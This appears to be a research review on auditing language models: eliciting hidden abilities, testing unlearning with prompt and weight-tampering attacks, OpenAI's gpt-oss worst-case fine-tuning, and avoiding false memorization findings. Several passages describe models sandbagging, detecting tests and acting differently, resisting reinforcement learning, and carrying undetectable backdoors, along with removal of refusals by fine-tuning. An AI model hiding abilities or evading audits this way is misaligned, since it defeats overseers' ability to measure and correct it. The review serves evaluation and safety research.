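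Good examples may also be missing for more ordinary reasons. Open-ended work such as research has no single correct solution to copy. A model that reasons at length before answering may develop its own way of reasoning, and Taylor and colleagues warn that training it on another model's solutions could disrupt that reasoning. The model's score might then fall even if the training removed some sandbagging.

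Reinforcement learning doesn't need example solutions, but it depends on the model's own attempts. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning. These models could keep their abilities hidden from it, but fine-tuning on example solutions quickly brought the abilities back. If a task has no example solutions and the model never performs at its best, neither kind of training is likely to reveal the ability.

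Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goal. A locked model follows a simple trained rule, and a little training against that rule seems to override it. A model pursuing a goal might do well on whatever task the auditor trains it on, to avoid further changes, and continue to underperform elsewhere. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their strong models had special training in the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to elicit than a naturally hidden ability would be.

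In other respects, a model that hides a capability for its own reasons could be easier to catch. Cedar and Oak never had to decide when or how to fail, because their training had determined both. A model without such training might have to work out which questions to get wrong and how to make the errors plausible. Taylor and colleagues think monitoring the model's written reasoning may be the best hope of detecting this, but it works only as long as models do such planning in writing.

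## What do tests that alter or inspect a model's weights add?

Most methods that brought out hidden abilities need access to the model's weights, or at least a service that will train the model on the auditor's data. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous auditing in general requires more than access to inputs and outputs. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box auditor, who has only that access, has to guess which ones matter. When the system refuses a request, she can't tell whether the model or a separate filter stopped it. A developer who learns which questions she asks can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

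### What each kind of access allows

Access to gradients allows gradient attacks, which on language models often produce strings that look like gibberish. A human tester, or a program that writes ordinary sentences, would be very unlikely to find these strings. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient search on an open model and sending the resulting strings to the closed one.

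An auditor with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, can alter them or read them. To alter them, she searches for a small change that makes the model misbehave. Gradients work better for this search than for one over text, because numbers can be changed by tiny amounts and words can't. She may also be able to put the model directly into a dangerous state without knowing the phrase that would trigger it.

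Casper and colleagues illustrate reading a model's activations with a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. To show that it doesn't, a black-box auditor can only collect examples of untailored answers. An auditor with access to the activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers. A successful classifier is less informative, since a model may represent a user's politics without acting on them. Such classifiers can also mislead, as the probes in the auditing game did when harmless quirks triggered them.

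Fine-tuning can bring back abilities and texts that safety training has suppressed, as it did with the novels that chatbots would not recite. Documentation and source code help an auditor fine-tune well, because finding settings that work can take weeks or months, and the developer has already found them. The developer's test results show the auditor what nobody has tested yet. With access to training data, an auditor can answer questions that prompts cannot. For example, researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed.

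Cen and Alur defend black-box tests, although they regard them as a minimum that often needs supplementing. They point out that the same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, depending on the developer's other choices. A bad answer from the finished model therefore shows a problem that a flaw in the training data can only suggest. Black-box tests also work on any architecture, so an auditor can run them on next year's model without redesigning them or knowing how either model works inside.

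This is a strong argument against relying on data and documents alone, but a weaker one against using the weights, which are part of the finished product. Cen and Alur also hold that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That is true only if the system responds to an auditor as it would to any other user, and a model that can detect tests may respond differently.

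A test that alters the weights has the opposite weakness, because it examines a model that nobody has deployed. If an auditor fine-tunes a chatbot until it answers dangerous questions, the developer can reply that customers will never use the fine-tuned version.

### Estimating attacks that nobody has tried

One answer to the developer is that altered weights may help to predict what future prompts will achieve. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $h_\theta(x)$ for the probability of harm on input $x$, and $S$ for the inputs an attacker can reach. Let $T$ be the set of weights that a tester can produce by tampering, including the original $\theta$. Then

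$$\max_{x \in S} h_\theta(x) \;\le\; \max_{\theta' \in T}\,\max_{x \in S} h_{\theta'}(x)$$

The right side can't be smaller than the left, because the original model is one of the options. But testers don't compute either maximum. Their searches over prompts and altered weights give only lower bounds on the left and right sides, respectively. If a tester tampers badly, the value she finds could be below even the left side. Only experiments can show whether tampering gives a safe overestimate in practice.

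Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran such experiments on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Each had gone through unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. The researchers measured what remained with WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

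They attacked every version in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the input. These included gradient searches, a search that used a language model to rewrite the prompt, and a handwritten prompt. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting its least important weights, or fine-tuning it. Each attack had to find one change that worked across all questions, so that it could not force the right letter on each question separately.

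The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for five of the eight unlearning methods. The last column is a score for conversation quality, out of 10.

| Unlearning method | Direct questions | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |
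| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best input attack. Fine-tuning overestimates how vulnerable the model is to prompts, so it gives a cautious estimate. The paper's introduction describes this as overestimating the model's robustness, which is the opposite of what the results show.

The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an attack that most of the research team had never seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 versions, so the estimate was too low for the other five.

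Milder forms of tampering were better at predicting which versions would resist prompts. Input attacks tended to do better on versions that were also more vulnerable to disturbed activations, deleted weights or fine-tuning on unrelated text. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict how well the most successful input attack would do. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in what the eleven attacks recovered, which suggests that many of them exploit related weaknesses.

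These results need replication before an auditor relies on them. The 65 versions are mostly successive snapshots of eight training runs on one small model, so they provide far fewer than 65 independent cases. Predictions were weaker for the institute's attack, and weaker still for its separate biology test. In the jailbreak experiments, fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but the researchers tested only nine models and found no clear evidence that tampering predicted which ones would resist prompts.

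A cautious estimate can also greatly overstate the risk. With the RR method, fine-tuning raised accuracy to 66%, while no input attack got above 28%. If a developer offers the model only through a chat window, an auditor who treats 66% as the risk may reject a product that none of its users could misuse. But the gap could equally mean that the five input attacks were weak, and this experiment can't rule out either explanation.

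### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Developers of unlearning methods usually test them with a battery of direct questions. Che and colleagues combine two such results into one score. If $A$ is accuracy on the hazardous questions and $U$ is general ability, each measured before and after unlearning, then

$$\text{unlearning score} = \frac{(A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}) - (U_{\text{before}} - U_{\text{after}})}{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{guessing}}}$$

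A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on the hazardous questions and has kept its other abilities. RR scored 0.96, the best of the eight methods, but fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy.

A single fine-tuning step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. So little harmless text is very unlikely to have taught the model the hazardous answers, which means most of them were probably still in its weights. The stated limit for the paper's fine-tuning attacks is 16 steps, although its list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50. Even 50 steps is little effort compared with the thousands of model runs that the gradient searches over prompts required.

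TAR, which was designed to withstand fine-tuning, was the only method that largely did, but the resulting model could barely hold a conversation.

Prompts alone can also recover supposedly forgotten material. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses an adaptive search in which a language model rewrites each question, guided by a score for how much of the forgotten answer the replies reveal. The search runs for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts per question. The table compares two closely related unlearning methods, NPO and SimNPO, on 100 WMDP-Bio questions and on TOFU, a test that asks about invented authors whose biographies the model has learned and then unlearned. The middle row for each test shows the result of sampling many replies without refining the prompt.

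| Test and procedure | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, direct question | 25% | 22% |
| WMDP-Bio, 1,000 samples | 44% | 26% |
| WMDP-Bio, REBEL | 60% | 33% |
| TOFU, direct question | 4.75% | 2% |
| TOFU, 1,000 samples | 18.75% | 45.25% |
| TOFU, REBEL | 36.25% | 60% |

On WMDP-Bio, the NPO and SimNPO models scored similarly on the standard measure, but REBEL recovered answers to 60 of 100 questions from the NPO model and 33 from the SimNPO model, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. On TOFU, where Rybak and colleagues used a much smaller model, REBEL recovered more answers from the SimNPO model, so neither method is consistently more robust. Repeated sampling, which needs no search, would have ranked the methods the same way as REBEL on each test. The percentages need some caution because the model that writes REBEL's prompts has the correct answers and could steer the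 target towards them.

Rybak and colleagues also fine-tuned the two WMDP models on some of the forgotten material, and both relearned it at a similar pace. An auditor using only that test would have missed the difference that adaptive prompts exposed. This fits the Llama 3 8B results, where aggressive fine-tuning usually gave an upper bound on what prompts could recover, but milder tampering better predicted which versions would resist them. Auditors therefore still need to attack a model with prompts to learn how well it resists them.

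Two stress tests from August 2026 found the same gap between scores on direct questions and scores under attack. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tested versions of Llama 3 8B unlearned with RMU and with SimNPO. On direct biology questions, the RMU version scored 25% and the SimNPO version 26%. Under the strongest of three attacks, the RMU version's score rose only to 28%, while the SimNPO version's rose to 60%.

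That strongest attack used gradients. The two prompt-only attacks left both models at about 25%, so an auditor without the weights would have judged the two methods equally good from those results. This is direct evidence for Casper and colleagues' argument, though it depends on the attacks chosen. On another model, unlearned with ELM, a multi-turn conversation recovered more than the gradient attack, 54% against 49%.

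RMU's resistance is less impressive than it looks because the method also damages harmless biology knowledge. Diamant and colleagues also wrote 100 harmless questions on neighbouring biology topics. The original model answered all of them correctly, while the RMU version answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would give. Any attempt to extract hazardous biology from a model that guesses on every biology question will fail, so an extraction test needs a companion test of what the model should still know. General benchmarks can miss this damage. On a second model, RMU lowered scores by about one point on a broad test of knowledge and by 51 points on the neighbouring questions.

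*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested four unlearning methods on TOFU with a measure called Forget Quality, which compares the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts. Three of the four scored above 0.91 out of 1. Adaptive prompts drew out the forgotten facts in 73% to 84% of cases, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% for a model with no unlearning. Translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in about 3% of cases, though under a different scoring rule, so rewording a test is no substitute for adapting it to the model's replies.

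The 73% to 84% rate is rough. The automated judge agreed with a person on only seven of ten replies. A comparison with a model that had never learned the facts would show how much of the rate comes from plausible guesses.

### When anyone can alter the weights

When a model's weights are published, anyone can download it, fine-tune away its refusals and share the result, as people have done with many open models. A prompt battery run on the original model therefore tests a version that a serious misuser won't use. Che and colleagues note that Meta's adversarial testing before the release of Llama 2 and Llama 3 was not reported to include any tampering.

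OpenAI did include it before publishing gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They left out a third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they judged the model far from dangerous there. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

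They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist tasks with a web browser. The effect was clearest on a set of long questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

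Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its score on harder, professional-level ones rose only within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. In simulated networks that required a long chain of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would probably be detected doing so on a live system.

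OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on two comparisons. It had already judged its closed model o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests, and about level with it on biology tests from the outside organisation SecureBio. The fine-tuned model was also generally better at biology than any open model people could already download, but usually by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little risk, and OpenAI published the weights.

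The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, since the team did not fine-tune the others in the same way. The absolute scores may be too low, because the training data were limited and the tools simple. They can also go out of date as methods of training and using the published weights improve, so an attacker in 2027 may exceed the maximum score measured in 2025. Wallace and colleagues warn against judging releases only by what each one adds. If ten developers in turn release a model two points better than the last, each adds little, but together they raise the best open model's score by 20 points.

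Another way to protect an open model is to leave dangerous material out of its training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%. The weights became public on November 4, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026).

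The 81% is good evidence that the released model can do a great deal of hacking. The removal lowered its score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of its 57.5-point gain over its predecessor. It also doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That could matter more than it sounds if those tasks are the most dangerous ones, but a total score doesn't show which tasks they are.

However, the 81% is nearly worthless as a limit on what someone with the weights can do. Moonshot's own 90.5% shows that the model can reach at least that score with the missing material, and other people can collect similar material. A more useful test would measure how much fine-tuning it takes to get from 81% back to 90.5%. If it takes a few hours, the removal will stop only people who don't bother to try. It will stop many more if the fine-tuning takes months of expert work.

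There is some reason to expect the shorter time. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes the model as built on the same base as its predecessor and differing mostly in later training. If Moonshot removed the material only from that later stage, the model still has whatever the base learned about hacking. OpenAI's experience also suggests that cutting data can have little effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's early training. Wallace and colleagues later removed refusals from gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut, and the two did about equally well on biology tests.

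Maier also notes that Moonshot's announcement was a launch post, less detailed than a technical report, and that outsiders could not check its figures until the weights were released. Once a model's weights are public, outsiders can run the fine-tuning test themselves, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model if the result is bad.

### What access to the weights leaves open

Testing at this level can be expensive. Che and colleagues worked with models of eight billion parameters, which a university can fine-tune. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, so storing its weights at one byte each takes about three terabytes, before any training. Few auditors have that hardware or OpenAI's training tools. Most misusers don't either, but one well-equipped group can remove the safeguards and publish the result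 for everyone else.

Fine-tuning tests depend on the auditor's skill as much as on hardware. Only one of nine fine-tuning settings had much effect on the TAR models, so an auditor who picked one at random would probably have missed the one that worked. A failed fine-tuning attack therefore needs a positive control as much as a failed jailbreak does.

Results from the weights also don't apply directly to a closed product. A company may filter the model's inputs and outputs, suspend suspicious accounts and offer no fine-tuning. Customers may then be unable to reach knowledge that fine-tuning recovers from the bare model, and the auditor has to attack the complete system to find out. The product can also be worse than tests of the bare model suggest, because a badly built filter can disclose its instructions or block harmless users even when the model refuses reliably on its own. Tests of the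 bare weights are directly relevant if the company sells fine-tuning or someone steals the weights.

Even a highly skilled auditor with the weights and ample computing power can miss some faults. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour when it appears in the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

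Their first construction defeats black-box tests of any model. The trainer adds a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message, and changes the output if it finds one. Nobody without the trainer's secret key can produce a valid signature, so no feasible number of queries, adaptive or not, will reveal an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who inspects the weights might still notice the signature checker.

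The second construction also hides the backdoor from inspection, but the proof covers only certain simple kinds of network, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. An honest trainer draws those numbers from a standard distribution, while a dishonest one uses a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern. Knowing the pattern lets the dishonest trainer change the model's decision on any input by altering that input slightly. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that researchers believe is infeasible, even with all the weights and the training data.

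This second proof does not extend to large language models, and neither construction is evidence that honest training would produce such a backdoor by accident. The proofs do show that there is no general guarantee that an auditor with enough access to a finished model can certify it free of backdoors. In the second construction, the trainer cheats only in choosing the random numbers. An auditor could prevent this by supplying the numbers herself and checking that the trainer used them, but she would need access to the training process before the model exists.

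## Can strong elicitation produce false findings?

An audit can falsely report that a model memorized a text, retained a fact or hid a skill. This risk grows with the power of the method. A search that can make a model output any text will also make it output the text the auditor is looking for, even if the model never memorized it. Similarly, training that can teach any skill can teach the one she suspects, even if the model lacked it before.

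The simplest example is asking a model to repeat text. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 32B Instruct the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries and asked it to repeat them exactly. It succeeded for 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 entries that appeared after its training ended. The model was copying from the prompt, but someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that it had memorized most of the training entries.

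No auditor would use that prompt, but a published method has a similar weakness. In 2024, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. One of their examples was hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". Cooper and colleagues repeated this on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, and found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token line. They then tried a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, which the model could not have seen in training, and found a 22-token prompt for its 23 tokens.

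The Brunson case barely passes. Cooper and colleagues had loosened the success rule to an average probability of 90% per token, so the model would produce the whole remark at least 9% of the time. The prompt also shares words with the remark, and the case might have failed if the test had penalized shared words. Passing this test does not establish that the model memorized Gretzky's line, though it may have.

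### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues' remedy is to run the same procedure on texts that the model cannot have memorized. The auditor collects $N$ control texts that resemble the suspect text in source, format and length but were not in the training data. She scores every text in the same way, for instance by the probability that the model completes it exactly from its opening. For a suspect text $s$ and controls $W_1, \ldots, W_N$, the conformal p-value is

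$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

Suppose two of 99 controls score at least as high as the suspect text. The p-value is then 3/100, or 0.03. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false finding would report memorization, but one who accepts only a 1% risk would not. To meet the 1% threshold, the suspect text has to score higher than all 99 controls. With only 19 controls, the p-value can't fall below 1/20, so no result could meet that threshold.

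If the model never saw the suspect text, and the text is otherwise like the controls, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the $N+1$ scores. Its chance of ranking in the top 1% is then at most 1%, whatever procedure produced the scores. If the procedure asks the model to repeat the text, for example, the controls score as high as the suspect text, so the test produces no finding. The 1% limit applies to each text separately, so an auditor who tests 1,000 unseen texts at that level should expect up to ten false findings. The limit doesn't hold if the controls are harder to predict than the suspect text for some reason other than memorization.

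Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. The model received 50 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 10 or 50.

| Measure | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches, training passages | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive level set by the later passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
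| Probability an ending must exceed for a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.000009 |
| Memorization rate after subtracting false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

For 10-token endings, the false-positive level is about 24% of the match rate on training passages. Predictable wording could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions, although the comparison can't show which ones. For 50-token endings, the 0.04% comes from a single match, in a passage that turned out to contain text from the training data.

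The last two rows use the probability of each ending instead of the model's most likely answer. A short ending must be almost certain before its probability is higher than ordinary predictability would explain, but for a long ending a probability of about nine in a million is enough. On this measure, the long endings give more evidence of memorization than the short ones, even though their raw match rate was ten times lower.

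Cooper and colleagues criticise several studies for relying on short matches without such a comparison, including the one that fine-tuned chatbots on Murakami's novels. That study did use machine-written stories to check whether learning the task alone could produce matches, but its headline percentages included matches as short as five words, which are much weaker evidence than its long matches.

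### Memorized text that the test misses or nobody can extract

The matched comparison limits false findings, but it does not limit how much memorized text an auditor misses. Even if a model had memorized all of Wikipedia, it would repeat old and new entries at equal rates when asked to repeat them, so the test would detect no memorization.

Passing the test also does not mean that a user could obtain the text. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. For *The Hunger Games*, the control was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel in the same series. They removed its quotations from older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", because the model had probably seen those. They used the probability of the most probable 50-token passage left in each control book as the threshold for the matching book in the training data.

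The thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. A single control book can't guarantee a false-positive rate, because its overlapping passages are not a random sample of unseen text. But the result does not depend on the exact threshold. Passages above it covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, and passages above a threshold 100,000 times higher still covered 55.6%.

An attacker would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ queries to have a 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would reach that 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 queries. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for text that passes the matched comparison and would appear within a realistic number of queries. A court deciding whether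 the weights contain a copy might use the 68.5%, while a publisher worried about what readers can get from a chatbot would care more about the 12.3%.

### Forgotten facts that the test supplies

False findings are a particular problem for unlearning. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to suppress it, and points out that data-protection law may require removal. When an auditor obtains a supposedly forgotten fact, the result shows that the method suppressed the fact rather than removed it only if the fact came from the model.

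Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that standard tests often leave this open. One of their examples is an attack on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. A gradient search tuned a string of 100 tokens to put before every question, and accuracy rose to nearly 55% on a test of about 1,300 four-option questions. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the string can carry roughly

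$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Encoding the right option for 55% of the questions takes about $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits. The true requirement is lower, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. The string is therefore long enough to store the answers.

Although the string could hold the answers, it may not have done so, because the search used fewer than ten questions and had no direct access to the other answers. Feng and colleagues tested the idea further by training a copy of a small Llama model on the test until it overfitted, then tuning a string against that copy with seven questions. Placing this string before the questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The gain may have come from answers carried in the string, but the ordinary model may also have known more biology than its first score showed.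 Tuning a string against a copy that had never trained on the test would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

The answer format also changed the result. With the tuned string, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when the researchers took the most probable letter from A to D as its answer, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. The higher score alone would suggest that the knowledge had come back in a usable form, but the lower score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because writing out an answer is harder than picking a letter.

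Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions correctly as well as reveal what it already knows. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU, the collection of facts about invented authors, so it can't have learned those facts in its original training. Yet when Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from a version of TOFU, its accuracy also rose on held-out questions. They attribute this to spurious patterns that the questions share. An auditor who saw the same rise in a model that had undergone unlearning could easily conclude, wrongly, that the unlearning had failed.

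Soft-token attacks are an extreme case. A model converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, and an attacker with the weights can skip the words and choose the numbers directly. A list chosen this way, called a "soft token", offers far more freedom than a real token. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for soft tokens that would make a model produce a given TOFU answer. Each soft token had 4,096 adjustable numbers in the models they tested.

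Eliciting the facts from Llama 2 7B took an average of 2.95 soft tokens after it had learned them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning, depending on which of seven methods was used. The original model, which had never seen the facts, needed 3.07. One soft token could also elicit 150 random characters that the model had not memorized, and ten could elicit more than 400.

Chen and colleagues gave their search the exact answer and ran a separate search for each answer. An attack is much less able to supply the answers itself if it must find one change that works for many questions, as in the tampering tests on Llama 3 8B, and if the auditor scores it on questions the search never used.

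Feng and colleagues recommend that testers declare an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add, and report results in several answer formats. They also recommend the short-prompt test, which three of them helped design, as a strict standard under which a text that passes counts as still present. The Brunson remark passed a slightly looser version of the test a year later, which is a good reason not to use the test without controls.

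### Comparison with a model that never knew

A more direct check is to apply the same procedure to a model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on 628 of the forgotten facts and tested them on 157 others. They chose the facts so that knowing some would not help with the rest. They then calculated a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tried.

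The rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing will score 25% by guessing, which gives a "recovery rate" of 42%. The 88% rate is far above that level, but a rate of 35%, for example, could mean that no knowledge was recovered.

For their dataset of invented people's birthdays, Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model that had not previously been trained on any of the birthdays. Its best score on the held-out ones was 31.2%, a little above guessing, so the fine-tuning taught it almost nothing about them. They could not do the same for real history, because every available copy of Llama 3 has been trained on some. Some of the recovery on real facts could therefore be better guessing, though probably not most of it.

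Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built the missing comparison for nine small open models. They further trained two copies of each model on invented facts, one with the facts to be forgotten and one without them. Their test checks whether a model predicts the facts to be forgotten better than similar facts it never saw. In all 45 runs it flagged the model trained on those facts, and in 44 it cleared the model trained without them.

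The number of control facts turned out to be crucial. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ controls, the smallest p-value that their test can produce is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}$$

With four controls, the smallest p-value the test can produce is 1/70. The study tested up to 20 unlearned models at once, so it needed p-values as low as 1/400 to flag a model. A test with four controls would therefore have passed all 820 unlearned models in the study, however much they remembered. With 16 controls, the minimum falls to 1/4,845, and the test flagged 498 of the models. Only 28% of those that passed were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts.

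### Drawing out an ability or teaching it

Abilities are harder to test this way than facts. An auditor can choose unrelated facts, but practice on one programming problem helps with the next. In the auditing game, for example, fine-tuning raised the scores of some benign models too. The kind of training also doesn't show whether a model already had an ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it could not have produced alone, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more likely.

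One clue is how much the model had to absorb from the training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this in bits. Just before the model trains on example $i$, they record $\ell_i = -\log_2 P(\text{correct answer})$, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. They subtract $L$, the finished model's average on new examples, and add up the differences:

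$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.5 after training on 1,000 examples. The first reaches 0.5 within ten examples, so it has absorbed at most 15 bits. The second improves steadily throughout and absorbs about 750. The first model probably had the ability already, while the second probably learned it from the examples.

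Experiments on models of 1 to 14 billion parameters support this distinction. As the dataset grew, the bits absorbed per example fell steadily when training drew out an existing ability, but rose at first when it taught a new one. Donoway and colleagues also report that teaching a model a component skill beforehand cut the information it needed for the main task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they randomly shuffled the answers as a control, the measure dropped to nearly zero.

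A related study, *Bits That Count*, found that a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, slightly more than Feng and colleagues' estimate for the biology answers. They might therefore be able to store the answers, even though they seem far too few to hold a new skill, so the model still needs to be tested on questions that the training did not include.

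A rapid early gain can also come from learning the answer format. A model that knows no chemistry may quickly learn to write "The answer is B" and get a higher score from an automatic grader. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

The content of the training data can be a better guide than its size to whether fine-tuning recovered knowledge or taught it. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakub Łucki and others in which an unlearned model scored 29.9% on hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on five samples from outside the forgotten material raised this to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning. Five samples of unrelated text can hardly have taught it hundreds of answers. Results are harder to interpret when the training text is close to the subject. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that even barely relevant text brought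 back some forgotten material and that more relevant text brought back more. The extra recovery could mean that the text was a better reminder or that it taught the model the material.

How quickly a model learns a fact in fine-tuning can also suggest whether it already held that fact. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) compared facts that a model already held but could not reliably produce with facts it did not hold. The model finished acquiring the first kind by the tenth pass through the training data, but was still acquiring the second kind up to the twentieth. But an auditor who sees only one model can't tell whether ten passes is fast, and Deeb and Roger note that some unlearning methods are designed to slow fine-tuning.

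Each of these clues is therefore stronger when the auditor gives the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves as much, the training explains the gain. The comparison model must learn about as well as the audited model, or it may fail to learn what a stronger model would from the same data. For the most capable models, the closest available comparison may be an earlier version, whose abilities are also uncertain.

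For some claims, it matters less whether elicitation taught the model an ability or revealed one it already had. If a hundred public examples are enough to make an open model dangerous, people can misuse it in either case.

### What an adaptive audit should report

An adaptive audit needs matched controls that receive the same effort as the target. Suppose each prompt has a 0.1% chance of a spurious success. An auditor who tries 1,000 prompts on a suspect text has a 63% chance of at least one spurious success, but if she tries only ten on each control, only about 1% of the controls will produce one. A spurious success on the suspect text will then look meaningful only because she tried more prompts on it.

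An auditor should fix the budget and the stopping rule in advance, and apply both to suspects and controls. If she stops at the first success but extends the search whenever it fails, the false-finding rate will keep growing. She should also report how many texts, prompts and training settings she tried, including those that produced nothing.

The audit also needs positive controls, which for hidden abilities can be password-locked models. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained more password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* to compare elicitation techniques. A procedure that succeeds on positive controls and fails on matched controls can support a finding in either direction, within the error rates measured on those controls.

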